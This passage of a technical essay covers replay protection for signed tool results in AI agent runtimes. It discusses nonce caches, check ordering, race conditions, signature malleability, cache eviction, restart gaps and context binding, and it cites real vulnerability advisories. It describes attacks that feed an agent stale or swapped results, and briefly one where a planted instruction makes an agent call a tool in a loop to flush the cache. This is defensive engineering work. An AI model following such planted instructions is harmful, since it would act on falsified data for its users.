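The verifier treats whichever copy arrives first as the original. If the attacker's copy arrives before the bank's, the verifier accepts it and rejects the bank's. This does no harm while the message is recent, because the two copies are identical.

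### Why the nonce goes in last

Steps 1 to 5 only read data, so a developer can reorder some of them to save time. Step 6 changes the cache and has to come after all the other checks.

If a verifier recorded the nonce before checking the signature, anyone who could reach the verifier could fill its cache with random nonces, without holding a key. An attacker who saw `k7Q2` in transit could also send a forged message with that nonce. The verifier would record `k7Q2`, reject the forgery for its bad signature, and then reject the bank's genuine result as a repeat. A relay gains little from this attack, since it can already drop the result. But someone who can only watch the traffic and send their own messages could use it to block results.

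Recording the nonce straight after the signature check is still too early if the signature covers only a header. If an attacker sent the bank's genuine header with the altered balance of 9200, the verifier would record `k7Q2` before it compared the digests and noticed the change. The genuine result would then be rejected as a replay. The verifier must also check the receiver before recording the nonce. Otherwise, if several agents share a cache, a message that reaches the wrong agent could use up the nonce before the right one receives it.

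*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks a signed user message before letting an agent call tools for that user. The gateway checks the time, then the HMAC, then the nonce. Microsoft's *agentmesh 3.7.0*, a preview of a toolkit that can sign MCP messages, uses the same order. In Sharif's draft, the verifier looks up the nonce at step 4 of ten, checks the signature at step 9 and stores the nonce at step 10. The early lookup is harmless because it leaves the cache unchanged, and it lets the verifier reject an obvious repeat without checking its signature.

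This order keeps junk out of the cache only if attackers cannot easily get a key that the verifier accepts. If a service lets anyone register a key, attackers can validly sign junk messages, and the service will store their nonces. Sharif therefore also requires rate limits on incoming messages.

### Two copies at the same moment

Large services run several copies of one program, called workers, to handle messages in parallel. If each worker checks for the nonce and stores it in separate operations, an attacker can get a message accepted twice by sending two copies at once.

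| Moment | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks for `k7Q2` and finds nothing | |
| 2 | | Looks for `k7Q2` and finds nothing |
| 3 | Stores `k7Q2` and admits the result | |
| 4 | | Stores `k7Q2` and admits the result |

An agent that receives "customer 8 has paid 5000 euros" twice could credit the customer twice, though receiving a bank balance twice may cause no damage.

The solution is an atomic insertion, which adds the entry only if it is absent and reports whether it did so. No other worker can act between the lookup and the insertion. Microsoft's code holds a lock during both steps. One of its tests verifies the same message twice and confirms that the second attempt fails, but it makes the attempts one after the other, so it does not test the race.

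Developers who follow Sharif's ten steps literally will create the race. Between looking up the nonce at step 4 and storing it at step 10, the verifier finds the sender's identity document, may ask a server whether its issuer has revoked it, and checks the signature, so the gap can last as long as a network request. Inserting the nonce atomically at step 10, and rejecting the message if the nonce is already stored, would close the gap and fit the draft's general rule that recipients must reject any nonce they have seen before.

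*0001 pop auth fixes*, the security log of a small project, records this mistake. The project's code called `Exists` and then `Store`, which let two simultaneous requests through. The developers rated the flaw critical and replaced the two calls with one atomic operation.

Larger products have had the same race condition with authorization codes, which a program may exchange only once for an access token. Apache's *OAuth2 Authorization Code Replay via TOCTOU in JCacheCodeDataProvider* describes how simultaneous requests could redeem one code several times in CXF, a framework for web services. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-CGR7Y3J8 · supabase/auth* reports a similar flaw in a login service. Two requests could read a code before either deleted it, and the delete command reported success even when it had deleted nothing. An attacker still needed a valid code and the client's credentials to exploit this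 flaw.

A lock in one program's memory does not protect a service that runs on several machines. According to the documentation of Attesto, a library for checking signed access requests, separate machines behind a load balancer need a shared store. The documentation suggests a database table that permits each identifier only once, or the command `INSERT ... ON CONFLICT DO NOTHING`. This command finishes without an error whether or not it adds a row, much like the delete command in the login service, so the verifier must read the number of rows added and reject the message if it is zero.

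### What should identify a message?

A verifier that stored the content hash of each accepted result, instead of its nonce, would reject a new, legitimate result whose content matched an earlier one. For example, if the balance is still 1200 euros at 10:04, the bank's new answer has the same digest, D₁₂₀₀, as the old one.

A hash of the whole message, including the time and the signature, avoids this false alarm. It fails in a different way, because an attacker can sometimes change the bytes of a message without making its signature invalid. ECDSA, the signature scheme in MCPS, allows exactly this. An ECDSA signature is a pair of numbers (*r*, *s*). To check the pair against the hash *e* of the signed data and the public key *Q*, the verifier computes a point on an elliptic curve:

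*R* = (*e*/*s*)·*G* + (*r*/*s*)·*Q*

Here *G* is a fixed point on the curve, and the divisions are modulo a fixed number *n*. The verifier accepts the signature if the x-coordinate of *R*, reduced modulo *n*, equals *r*. An attacker without the private key can replace *s* with *n* − *s*, which equals −*s* modulo *n*. Both terms then change sign, so the verifier gets −*R* instead of *R*. A point and its negative have the same x-coordinate, so the verifier also accepts (*r*, *n* − *s*).

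At 10:04 the attacker could therefore deliver the old balance with the second form of the signature. A cache of message hashes would treat the message as new. But the attacker cannot change the nonce, `k7Q2`, because the signature covers it, so a cache of nonces would recognise the repeat. Sharif therefore requires verifiers to identify messages by the nonce string, not the message bytes. The draft also requires signers to use the smaller of *s* and *n* − *s*. That rule alone would not stop the attack, because the draft advises verifiers to convert a larger *s* and continue the check.

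The same problem affected OpenZeppelin Contracts, a library for blockchain programs. According to OSV's *GHSA-4h98-2769-gh6h*, the library accepted signatures in both a 65-byte form and a compact form. If a program recorded the signature as used, a user could submit it again in the other form. Programs that recorded the signed message or its nonce were safe.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, had a series of related flaws in early 2026. Its telephone feature receives webhooks, which are web requests that report events such as an incoming call. The phone services sign these requests, but OpenClaw's replay checks could fail to recognise a repeat:

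- For Twilio, OpenClaw took the identifier from a header that the signature did not cover. An attacker could change only that header and send the request again, as GitLab's *GHSA-gcj7-r3hg-m7w6* (2026) reports.
- For version 2 of Plivo's signatures, which cover the base web address and a nonce, the replay key also included the unsigned query at the end of the address. Mondoo's *GHSA-cg6c-q2hx-69h7* explains that any change to the query made the request look new.
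- For Plivo's version 3, OpenClaw put the query parameters in a standard order before checking the signature but hashed the original address for the cache. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-41395* (2026), an attacker could get past the cache by reordering the parameters.
- For Telnyx, OpenClaw treated the same signature in two base64 alphabets as two requests, according to GitLab's *GHSA-m958-864j-xq5w* (2026).
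- OpenClaw also gave each Twilio event a random identifier every time it parsed the request. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32053* (2026) notes that a repeated event could then pass as new, so the attacker did not have to change anything.

One rule would have prevented all five flaws. If an attacker without the key can turn message *m* into *m′*, and the verifier accepts the signatures on both, the cache must give both the same identifier. A signed nonce satisfies this rule as long as the signed bytes show clearly where the nonce begins and ends.

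Microsoft's preview code does not quite meet that condition. It computes the HMAC over the time, nonce and payload, joined by colons, and the verification function does not check whether the nonce contains a colon. A message with the nonce `n1` and the payload `balance:1200` therefore has the same HMAC as a message with the nonce `n1:balance` and the payload `1200`. An attacker can move the start of an old payload into the nonce to get a nonce that is not in the cache. A JSON object would lose its opening bracket this way and no longer parse, so the problem mainly affects plain text. The developers could fix it by allowing only letters and digits in nonces. MCPS avoids it by signing a JSON object in which each value has a named field.

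The cache entry should also include the signer. If the cache held only nonces, another tool that saw `k7Q2` in transit could sign a message with the same nonce and deliver it before the bank's. The verifier would accept that message and then reject the bank's balance as a repeat. Sharif's draft uses only the nonce string as the cache key, so anyone with an accepted signing key could carry out this attack. Wiz's *GHSA-v2jf-442r-6mjh*, an advisory on nebula-mesh, recommends storing the host and the nonce together.

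### How long should a nonce be?

Two random nonces can be the same by chance. *N* nonces form about *N*²/2 pairs, and each pair of *b*-bit nonces matches with probability 2⁻ᵇ. While the result is small, the probability of at least one match is therefore about

*P* ≈ *N*² / 2ᵇ⁺¹

For 30,000 nonces of 32 bits, the probability that at least two match by chance is 9 × 10⁸ / 2³³, or about 10%. MCPS uses 16 random bytes, or 128 bits, which reduces the probability to about 10⁻³⁰. *N* is the number of nonces in the cache at one time, not the number the signer has ever used. A cache that keeps each nonce for six minutes holds about 30,000 nonces at 83 messages per second.

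Short nonces make a system less reliable before they make it less secure. When two nonces match by chance, the verifier rejects a genuine result and the agent has to call the tool again, but the match does not let an attacker replay a message.

Engineers have disagreed about how long a nonce should be. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, defines a way for a program to prove that it holds the key for an access token. The program signs a proof for each request, and each proof contains a unique identifier called `jti`. In December 2020, Denis argued on the working group's mailing list that the draft's 96-bit minimum for `jti` was too long for a window of a few minutes. Neil wrote on the list that a simple counter would be enough if the server kept a separate list for each client.

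The nonce needs to be unique only for its signer, because the signature prevents anyone else from changing it. A counter can meet this requirement, but it must continue from the right number after a restart, and processes that share a signing key have to coordinate it. Sixteen random bytes avoid both problems and take only 12 bytes more than a 32-bit counter, before any text encoding.

Verifiers also need to limit the length of nonces, since they store the ones they accept. *0001 pop auth fixes* caps nonces at 128 bytes and requires a fixed format.

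### Nonces that the verifier chooses

In the examples so far, the bank generates the nonce and the verifier stores the ones it has accepted. The verifier can also generate a random nonce and send it with the request. The bank includes this nonce in the signed result, and the verifier compares it with the one it sent. When the agent asks for the balance at 10:04, the runtime sends a new nonce, `z9Fm`. The replayed result contains the nonce from the 10:00 request, so the verifier rejects it, even if it has no record of past messages.

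| | The signer chooses | The verifier chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Check | Is the nonce absent from the cache? | Is it the nonce sent with this request? |
| Stored data | Nonces of accepted messages | Nonces of open requests |
| Requirement | Unique for each signer | Unique and unpredictable |
| Unrequested messages | Possible | Impossible |

A nonce chosen by the verifier must be unpredictable. Otherwise, an attacker could guess it, request a signed balance from the bank in advance, and deliver that balance later. Having the verifier choose the nonce also helps against results that an attacker has withheld, which a cache cannot recognise because it does not contain their nonces.

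The verifier must accept the answer and remove its nonce from the list of open requests in one atomic step. Otherwise, a second copy of the answer would also match. Some systems let several messages use the same server nonce for a short time, so a match shows only that a message is recent. In *DPoP & resource leaks*, a discussion about a security standard for financial services, one participant points out that a server nonce alone does not prevent repeats, but tracking the `jti` does. *DPoP nonces + per-jkt jti replay tables*, from the payment project oid4pay, tells developers to keep the two mechanisms separate. There, the server nonce prevents programs from preparing proofs in advance, and a separate table for each signing key catches repeated proofs.

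A developer can forget the comparison without noticing, because honest messages pass with or without it. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, found this mistake while testing signed records of agents' actions. Project Veraison is open-source software that checks whether a remote machine is in a known good state. The machine proves its state with a quote, which is a statement signed by its security chip (TPM). Veraison sends a new nonce for each session, and the chip includes it in the signed quote.

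But tpm-enacttrust, the Veraison component that evaluates these quotes, checked only the signature and the machine's measurements. It never compared the quote's nonce with the session's, so it accepted an old quote in a new session. Veraison also copied the session's nonce into its verdict, which made it look as if the comparison had taken place. Sokolov read the source code of five such components and found that only the two for TPMs skipped the comparison.

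Sokolov's repair adds a line of code that passes on the nonce from the quote, and a short policy that compares it with the session's nonce. With both in place, Veraison approved a quote in its own session and rejected the same bytes in a new one. Sokolov used an emulated TPM and ran the replay only against tpm-enacttrust. These limits hardly weaken the finding, because the missing comparison is visible in the code.

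Sokolov reported the problem in June 2026. A contributor's proposed change of 10 July passes on the nonce and adds replay tests, but leaves out the policy that compares the nonces. Veraison stores the two nonces in different base64 alphabets, so the policy must also convert them to the same one before comparing them. Without the conversion, it would reject genuine quotes, whereas in OpenClaw the same difference in encoding let repeated requests through.

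### Honest repeats

A nonce can repeat without an attack. If a connection breaks, the sender may not know whether a message arrived and may send the same bytes again. Documentation from Avalanche, a blockchain network, warns merchants that network problems can cause a payment notification to arrive twice, and advises them to record which payments they have already fulfilled.

If the bank's first copy never reached the verifier, its nonce is not in the cache and the second copy passes. If the first copy did arrive, the runtime already has the balance, and the verifier can drop the second copy without stopping the agent's task. The difficult case is a crash after the verifier stores the nonce but before the runtime saves the result. The verifier then rejects the second copy, although the agent never received the balance.

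The runtime can ask the bank again and get a new result with a new nonce. This is harmless for a balance, but repeating a payment request could make the bank pay twice. The verifier's cache cannot prevent that, because the bank's second confirmation would be a genuine new message, so the bank's tool has to recognise the repeated request. Saving the nonce and the result in one database transaction would prevent the problem on the agent's side, since the verifier would store both or neither.

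Gateways that save results for reuse cause a similar conflict. If a gateway answers the 10:04 request with its saved copy of the 10:00 balance, it does what the attacker does, and the verifier rejects the message. The runtime can avoid this by saving results itself, after the verifier has accepted them. Or the gateway can sign the saved result again with its own key, a new nonce and the original time. The agent then has to trust the gateway about the age of the balance, but it can decide whether four minutes is too old.

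The most common repeats occur between the runtime and the model. Many model services keep no memory between requests, so the runtime resends earlier tool results on every turn. If the next ten requests contain the bank's signed balance, a verifier that checked nonces on this path would accept the first request and reject the other nine.

The verifier should check the nonce once, when the result first enters the runtime from the tool. A program can repeat the signature and hash checks whenever it loads a saved conversation, but repeating the nonce and timestamp checks isn't useful, because the nonce will already be in the cache and the timestamp will eventually be too old.

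An attacker with access to saved conversations could exploit this by replacing one signed balance with another. To prevent the swap, the runtime can record each tool call's nonce when it admits the result, and protect that record with a MAC under its own key. When it loads the conversation, it compares the nonces with the record. The attacker could still restore a complete older conversation together with its record, just as an older signed pair passed the check in Dhekne's tests. To detect that, the runtime would need to keep the latest version number somewhere the attacker cannot change it.

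## How long must the cache remember, and what if it fills or restarts?

A verifier that kept every nonce forever would eventually run out of memory. It can safely delete a nonce once the message that carried it is too old to pass the time check.

### The retention rule

Let *t* be the time in the signed header, *now* the time on the verifier's clock, and *W* the freshness window. The verifier accepts a message only while

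|*now* − *t*| ≤ *W*

The message can therefore pass until *t* + *W*, so the cache must hold its nonce until then. With a 300-second window, the bank's result from 10:00:00 can pass until 10:05:00, and the verifier may delete `k7Q2` just after that.

The simpler rule of deleting each nonce *W* seconds after it arrives fails for messages dated in the future. Suppose the bank's clock is four minutes fast. A result that arrives at 10:00:00 carries the time 10:04:00, and the verifier accepts it because four minutes is within the five-minute window. The result stays acceptable until 10:09:00, so if the verifier deletes the nonce at 10:05:00, an attacker has four minutes to replay the balance. In the worst case, a message carries a time *W* ahead of the verifier's clock and stays acceptable for 2*W* after it arrives.

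Since the date is signed, the attacker needs a signer whose clock is already fast, or a way to set that clock forward.

Some stores, including the one Kodathala's gateway uses, delete entries automatically after a set lifetime. The gateway sets an expiry when it inserts each nonce. For these stores, the safe lifetime is *t* + *W* − *now*, plus about a second for rounding. A fixed lifetime of 2*W* is also safe but uses more memory.

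Under Sharif's MCPS draft, verifiers must keep nonces for at least the window plus the clock tolerance, which is 360 seconds by default, and should delete nonces whose timestamps have left the acceptance window. The second rule is the safer guide because if a message is dated 60 seconds ahead, a verifier that counts 360 seconds from its arrival will delete the nonce one minute too early. The draft's timestamp rule limits only how old a message can be, so a developer has to add a limit for future dates. Without one, a message dated next year would stay acceptable until next year, and the cache would have to hold its nonce all that time.

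### How much memory does this take?

If *r* messages arrive each second and the cache keeps each nonce for *L* seconds, it holds *r* × *L* entries. The table gives the result for 100 messages a second.

| Window | Nonce kept for | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 300 s, all messages on time | 300 s | 30,000 |
| 300 s, all messages dated 300 s ahead | 600 s | 60,000 |
| MCPS, shortest permitted window plus tolerance | 90 s | 9,000 |
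| MCPS, default window plus tolerance | 360 s | 36,000 |
| MCPS, longest permitted window plus tolerance | 3,660 s | 366,000 |

Assuming each entry takes 100 bytes, 60,000 entries take 6 megabytes and 366,000 take about 37, which most servers can spare. Lookups are also fast. Maloyan and Namiot measured a median of 0.1 milliseconds to look up and insert a nonce, and 0.3 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. Their cache was small, but a hash table takes about as long to search with a million entries as with a thousand.

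For machines with very little memory, Sharif permits a Bloom filter. This is an array of bits in which each nonce sets several positions chosen by hash functions. If all the positions for a new nonce are already set, the verifier treats the nonce as a repeat. The filter never misses a nonce that it has stored, but it sometimes rejects a new one whose positions other nonces happen to have set. To keep the rate of such false alarms at *p*, the filter needs about

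1.44 × log₂(1/*p*) bits per entry

For *p* = 10⁻⁶ this comes to 29 bits per entry, so 60,000 entries fit into about 216 kilobytes. At 100 messages a second, the verifier would reject a genuine result roughly every three hours, compared with every ten seconds for *p* = 10⁻³.

An ordinary Bloom filter can't delete individual entries, because other nonces may share their bits. Using two filters avoids this problem. The verifier checks both but inserts only into the newer one, and after each full retention period it discards the older filter and starts an empty one. This doubles the memory. The extra complexity and false alarms are rarely worth it to save a few megabytes.

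### When the cache is full

Developers usually cap the size of a cache so that a flood of messages can't exhaust the machine's memory. The verifier then needs a rule for what to do when the cache is full, and deleting the oldest entry can let replays through.

AttestMCP, an MCP extension proposed by Maloyan and Namiot, keeps 1,000 nonces per server and accepts each message for 30 seconds. That is enough for about 33 results a second (1,000 / 30). At higher rates, 1,000 newer nonces arrive before the oldest message expires. The next table shows what happens then if the client deletes the oldest nonce first and each result arrives as soon as the server signs it. The figures are calculated from the two published parameters, not taken from a test.

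| Results per second | Nonce stays in the cache for | Time left for a replay |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 30 s | None |
| 50 | 20 s | 10 s |
| 100 | 10 s | 20 s |
| 1,000 | 1 s | 29 s |

An agent that checks one balance before each payment will stay well below 33 results a second. But an attacker might raise the rate, for instance by planting an instruction that makes the agent call a lightweight tool on the same server in a loop. A relay can also create a burst by holding results back. At 20 results a second, it could hold the last 30 seconds' results, deliver `k7Q2`, and then release the other 600 at once. Twenty seconds later, another 400 results would have arrived and pushed `k7Q2` out of the cache, although the client would accept its message for ten more seconds.

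AttestMCP keeps a separate list for each server, so a busy weather tool can't push out the bank's nonces. MCPS stores only the nonce string, and Sharif's draft doesn't reserve space for each signer. Suppose the store holds 36,000 entries, and an attacker with one accepted key sends 5,000 validly signed messages a second. After about seven seconds, the new nonces have displaced every older one, including the bank's, and the attacker has almost six minutes to replay the balance. The draft requires rate limits and the deletion of expired nonces, and allows evicting the least recently used entry only "as a last resort". The rate limit matters most here, because the cache never overflows if the verifier accepts at most *r* messages a second from each signer and reserves *r* × 2*W* entries for that signer.

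A verifier without such a limit has two safer choices than deleting the oldest entry. The first is to refuse all new messages while the cache is full. At 100 results a second, an AttestMCP client that did this would accept results for ten seconds and then none for the next twenty. This blocks replays, but it lets anyone who can fill the cache stop the agent's work.

The verifier can also delete the oldest entry and remember its timestamp. If it then refuses every message with that timestamp or an earlier one, a replay of the deleted message will fail. New results still get through, but the verifier also refuses genuine results that arrive too late. At 100 results a second and 1,000 entries, it would refuse a result that took more than about ten seconds to arrive. Ghosh's PCM uses this method.

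### Restarts and replicas

A cache held in memory is lost when the program restarts. If the verifier accepts the balance at 10:00 and restarts at 10:02, it will also accept a replay at 10:04, because the replay is within the window and the new cache is empty. In Ghosh's benchmark, a model of an in-memory cache missed all ten replays that followed a restart. An attacker who can crash the verifier can cause the restart.

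Writing each nonce to disk before releasing the result would preserve the record, but it would require a disk write for every tool call. A verifier with no saved record could instead refuse all messages until every message it might have accepted before the restart has expired. That takes *W*, or 2*W* if some of them carried future dates. With a 300-second window, 2*W* is ten minutes, and few operators would accept such a pause after every software update. PCM's rule is much less disruptive because the verifier refuses only messages signed before the restart.

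Replicas, which are copies of the verifier on separate machines, have to share one store, or each could accept the same result once. Kodathala's design assumes such a store. If the store doesn't respond, the verifier has to reject the result, because otherwise an attacker could disable replay protection by overloading the store. A store that copies its data to a standby machine with a short delay can also lose its newest entries when the standby takes over. This risk may be tolerable for a bank balance, but a result that triggers a payment justifies waiting until both machines have stored the nonce.

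### PCM's replay algorithm

PCM combines a window, a list of nonces, a limit on memory and a rule for restarts. The receiver keeps one state with three settings: *W*, the window, is 300 seconds by default; *P*, the capacity, is 4,096 entries per sender; and `started` is the time at which the receiver created the state. For each sender, the state also holds a list called `seen` and a timestamp called `floor`. In plain words, Ghosh's algorithm works like this, with *t* as the signed time and *s* as the sender:

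```
replay(message, now, record):
  1  refuse if t is not a real time
  2  refuse if |now − t| > W, or if t < started
  3  refuse if t ≤ floor[s]
  4  refuse if the nonce is in seen[s]
  5  if record is true:
  6      append (nonce, t) to seen[s]
  7      while the first entry has t' < now − W: remove it
  8      while seen[s] has more than P entries:
  9          remove the first entry; floor[s] = max(floor[s], t')
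 10  return "fresh"
```

Line 1 catches dates that have the right format but don't exist, such as a day in month 13. Line 2 applies the window and rejects messages from before the state existed. Line 3 rejects messages that are too old for the shortened list, and line 4 is the ordinary nonce check.

A sender, *s*, is the pair of the signing key and the agent's name. A name is unique only within one signer's records, so two agents may both be named `uid:990101`. If PCM identified senders by name alone, one agent could raise the other's floor or use up its nonces.

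Line 5 determines whether the message uses up its nonce. A PCM message refers to a schema, a document that defines the message's fields. If the receiver doesn't have the schema yet, `record` is false, and the sender can deliver the same message again later. A message for another receiver never reaches the algorithm. PCM still records a message that it later rejects for bad evidence or missing permission, since it would reject the message again. PCM can safely store the nonce before it finishes these checks because the signature covers the whole message, not just a header.

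Line 7 removes entries that have left the window. Lines 8 and 9 enforce the capacity by removing the entry that arrived first and raising the floor to its timestamp. Messages can arrive out of order, so an entry removed later may have an older timestamp, in which case the floor stays where it is.

Removing the entry with the oldest timestamp would also be safe, but the two rules can accept different messages. For example, if the cache can hold two entries and messages arrive with timestamps 5, 3 and 6, PCM removes the first arrival and the floor becomes 5, while the other rule removes the oldest timestamp and the floor becomes 3. If a genuine message with timestamp 4 then arrives late, PCM refuses it and the other rule accepts it. Ghosh fixes one removal order so that independently written verifiers agree.

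#### The at-most-once proof

Ghosh proves that a receiver accepts each message at most once. Suppose the receiver accepted a message with time *t* at *now*₁, and someone delivers it again at *now*₂. The signature prevents any change to the time or nonce, so whether the receiver accepts the message again depends only on what has happened to its cache entry since.

| What happened to the entry | Why the second copy fails |
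|---|---|
| It is still in `seen` | Line 4 finds the nonce |
| Line 7 removed it at some moment *now′* | *t* < *now′* − *W* ≤ *now*₂ − *W*, so line 2 finds it too old |
| Line 9 removed it | The floor is now at least *t*, so line 3 refuses the message |
| A restart erased it | *t* ≤ *now*₁ < `started`, so line 2 refuses the message |

An entry can disappear only in these ways, and after each one a check still rejects the message. The proof is convincing under its assumptions, but a real receiver can violate them without detecting it.

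The last row assumes that *t* ≤ *now*₁, meaning the message wasn't dated in the future when it first arrived. The theorem states this condition, but line 2 doesn't enforce it, since it allows dates up to 300 seconds ahead. For example, a result from the bank whose clock is four minutes fast arrives at 10:00, dated 10:04. The receiver restarts at 10:01, and an attacker delivers the result again at 10:02. The receiver accepts it a second time because 10:04 is later than `started` and within the window, the floor is unset, and the list is empty.

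A stricter limit on future dates would close this gap. If the receiver accepted dates at most *F* seconds ahead, and after a restart refused every message dated before `started` + *F*, no message from before the restart could pass. With *F* = 5, the receiver would refuse results for about five seconds after each restart.

The second row assumes that the receiver's clock never moves backwards. Suppose the clock runs two minutes fast, reaches 10:05:10, and the receiver removes `k7Q2`. The operating system then corrects the clock to 10:03:10. The 10:00 result is within the window again, but its nonce is gone, so a replay succeeds. PCM could prevent this by raising the floor in line 7 as well as in line 9. While the clock runs normally, that change would refuse no additional messages, because line 2 already refuses them as too old.

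Clock corrections can also affect the nonce check if the verifier uses timestamps to decide which nonces to delete. Sharif's draft describes the check as a second layer of protection that doesn't depend on timestamps, but that isn't true for such a verifier. The draft does recommend synchronised clocks for its two highest trust levels.

Restored backups break the fourth row in another way. If an operator restores a virtual machine from a snapshot taken at 9:00, the receiver gets back its 9:00 list and its old value of `started`. A message it accepted at 10:00 is missing from that list and is dated later than `started`, so neither check catches a replay of it. The receiver should therefore set `started` to the time of the restoration.

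The proof also requires all replicas that answer under one identity to share state. Ghosh's implementation keeps the state in each process, so an operator with several replicas has to send each sender's messages to a single replica. That works until the operator adds or removes a replica and some senders move to a different one. Say the bank's messages move from replica A to replica B at 10:02, and B has been running for a week. When the attacker replays the 10:00 result at 10:04, B has no record of the nonce and its `started` time is a week old, so it accepts the replay. To prevent this, B would have to set the bank's floor to the time of the move before accepting any of the bank's messages.

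#### What it costs honest senders

To avoid replays, PCM refuses some genuine messages. After a restart, it refuses every result that a sender signed before the restart but the receiver hadn't yet processed. If the sender's clock is two seconds slow, PCM also refuses results signed in the first two seconds after the restart. Ghosh's remedy is for the sender to ask again for a newly signed message. For a balance, this takes one more call, but repeating a payment request could result in paying twice.

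At high rates, the 4,096-entry limit shortens the time a message may spend in transit. The list fills within the 300-second window if a sender exceeds 4,096 / 300, or about 13.7, messages a second. At a higher rate of *r* messages a second, if messages arrive in order, the floor is about 4,096 / *r* seconds behind the newest message.

| Messages per second from one sender | Longest delay that PCM tolerates |
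|---|---|
| 10 | 300 s |
| 50 | 82 s |
| 100 | 41 s |
| 1,000 | 4 s |

Most networks deliver messages within four seconds, so this is a minor drawback. A slow tool isn't affected, because the signer dates the message when it signs it, not when the agent makes the request. Results that wait in a queue are more likely to be affected.

One wrong timestamp can do more damage. Suppose a sender's clock jumps four minutes ahead at 10:00:00, and the sender signs one message with the time 10:04:00 before the clock corrects itself. At 100 messages a second, that entry reaches the front of a full list after 41 seconds. Line 9 removes it and raises the floor to 10:04:00. The receiver then refuses every genuine message the sender signs until 10:04:00, an outage of more than three minutes. A tighter limit on future timestamps would shorten this outage and close the gap after restarts, so it seems a better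 default than allowing 300 seconds in both directions.

### Older protocols with the same problem

Network protocols faced these questions long before AI agents did, and some of their answers avoid a large cache altogether.

*The Kerberos Network Authentication Service (V5)* (Neuman, Yu and colleagues, 2005) specifies Kerberos, the login protocol most similar to the design described so far. Kerberos is based on the Needham–Schroeder protocol of 1978, which used challenges, the equivalent of nonces that the verifier chooses. In 1981, Denning and Sacco recommended timestamps instead and argued that clocks accurate to the minute would be enough. Timestamps avoid the extra messages that a challenge requires, but a copied message stays valid until the time window closes.

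In Kerberos, a client proves its identity to a service with a short encrypted record called an authenticator. According to the MIT Kerberos documentation page *replay cache*, the cache keeps track of authenticators until their five-minute window expires. In the page's example of a replay attack, a user deletes the first message in a mailbox and an attacker repeats the command. The server then deletes a different message, because another one is now first.

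MIT says only that the cache mitigates such attacks "somewhat". If two services use the same name, an attacker may still be able to record an authenticator from the first and replay it to the second. This resembles the replica problem, except that the two programs may do entirely different things. Two agents that share one identity but keep separate nonce caches would have the same weakness.

The retention rule also applies to DPoP. To catch every repeat, a server must store each proof's identifier, the `jti`, for as long as it would accept the proof. Each DPoP proof accompanies a single web request, so the server can keep the acceptance window short and the list small. A tool result may need a longer window, especially if it waits in a queue before the agent reads it.

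IPsec, which protects traffic between machines or whole networks, uses a counter instead of random nonces. The sender numbers its packets, and the receiver stores the highest number it has accepted, along with one bit for each number just below it. With a window of 64 and a highest number of 1,000, the receiver tracks 937 to 1,000. It refuses packet 936 as too old, and accepts packet 990 only if its bit is still clear. When packet 1,001 arrives and passes its authentication check, the window moves up by one.

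This takes only 64 bits and one counter, whatever the traffic, and needs no clock. The lower edge of the window works like PCM's floor and has a similar drawback, because the receiver refuses a packet that is delayed while 64 later ones arrive. For tool results, the bank would have to keep a separate counter for each agent, and after a restart either continue it correctly or begin again with a new key. This is practical for a long session between one tool and one agent, but awkward for a tool with thousands of occasional users.

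TLS 1.3 has an optional feature, called early data, that is vulnerable to replay. It lets a client that has connected to a server before send a request with its first message. The server hasn't yet contributed a fresh random value, so an attacker can copy that message and send it again. To detect this, the server can keep a record of recent first messages, which is a nonce cache. It can also refuse the early data and continue with the ordinary handshake, in which both sides contribute fresh values. The client then sends its request again.

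A verifier of tool results could use the same fallback. It could switch to nonces that it chooses itself, which need no record of past messages, during the first minutes after a restart or whenever its cache is full or its shared store doesn't respond. The tool would have to support this, and results that the agent didn't request would have to wait.

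## What can an attacker do with a genuine result the cache has not seen?

A nonce cache rejects only messages that the verifier has already accepted. An attacker who intercepts a result before it arrives can still use it once, because its signature is valid, its digest matches and its nonce is new. The attacker can choose when to deliver the result, who receives it and which question it appears to answer.

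This can be detected only if the bank signs some details of the circumstances in which it made the result, and the verifier compares those details with its own circumstances. This is called context binding.

| Misuse of a genuine result | Signed field that exposes it | The verifier compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered late, for a later call | Call identifier, or a nonce from the request | The call it is waiting for |
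| Delivered as the answer to another question | Hash of the request | The hash of the request it sent |
| Delivered to another agent | Intended receiver | Its own name |
| Delivered in another conversation | Session and turn | The current session and turn |
| Delivered out of order, or left out | Sequence number, or hash of the previous message | The last message it accepted |

### A balance held back for four minutes

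Suppose the relay withholds the bank's 10:00 answer. The agent's call times out, the money leaves account 17 at 10:02, and the agent asks for the balance again at 10:04. The relay discards the bank's new answer and delivers the one from 10:00. The nonce `k7Q2` is not in the verifier's cache, and the result is 240 seconds old, which is within the 300-second window, so the verifier accepts a balance of 1200 euros even though the account is now empty.

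A 30-second window would have stopped this delivery, but the relay could still hold a result back for 29 seconds. A hash of the request doesn't help, because the agent asked the same question both times, so both requests have the same hash.

The bank can tie each result to its call by signing a call identifier. The runtime assigns `c-41` to the first call and `c-42` to the second, and the bank includes the identifier in the signed header. At 10:04 the runtime is waiting for `c-42`, so it rejects a result for `c-41`. Identifiers must never repeat, so if the runtime starts counting from 1 in every session, the bank has to sign a session identifier as well.

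### The answer to a different question

An agent may request the balances of accounts 17 and 18 at the same time, and a relay can swap the two results. In the running example the result names the account, so a runtime that checks the name would detect the swap. Many tools return only something like `{"available":1200,"currency":"EUR"}`, which does not name the account.

The bank can prevent the swap by signing a hash of the request, H(κ(request)), where the request contains the tool's name and arguments. The runtime hashes its own request about account 18, gets a different digest and rejects the result.

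This also exposes changes to the request. If the relay changes 18 to 17 on the way to the bank, the bank answers the altered request and signs its hash, which doesn't match the hash of the request the runtime sent. Detecting the mismatch then is early enough for a balance query, but with a payment the bank would already have moved the money. The runtime should therefore sign requests that change something, and the bank should check the signature before acting.

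*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a design in which the agent's runtime makes a receipt for each tool call, with an HMAC over the receipt's identifier, the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, and the time. If the verifier compares the input hash, a receipt for account 17 can't pass as one for account 18. But the HMAC doesn't cover a session, receiver or nonce from the request, so a receipt from 10:00 can still pass as the answer to the same question at 10:04 unless the verifier has recorded which receipt belongs to which call.

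#### Would the model notice?

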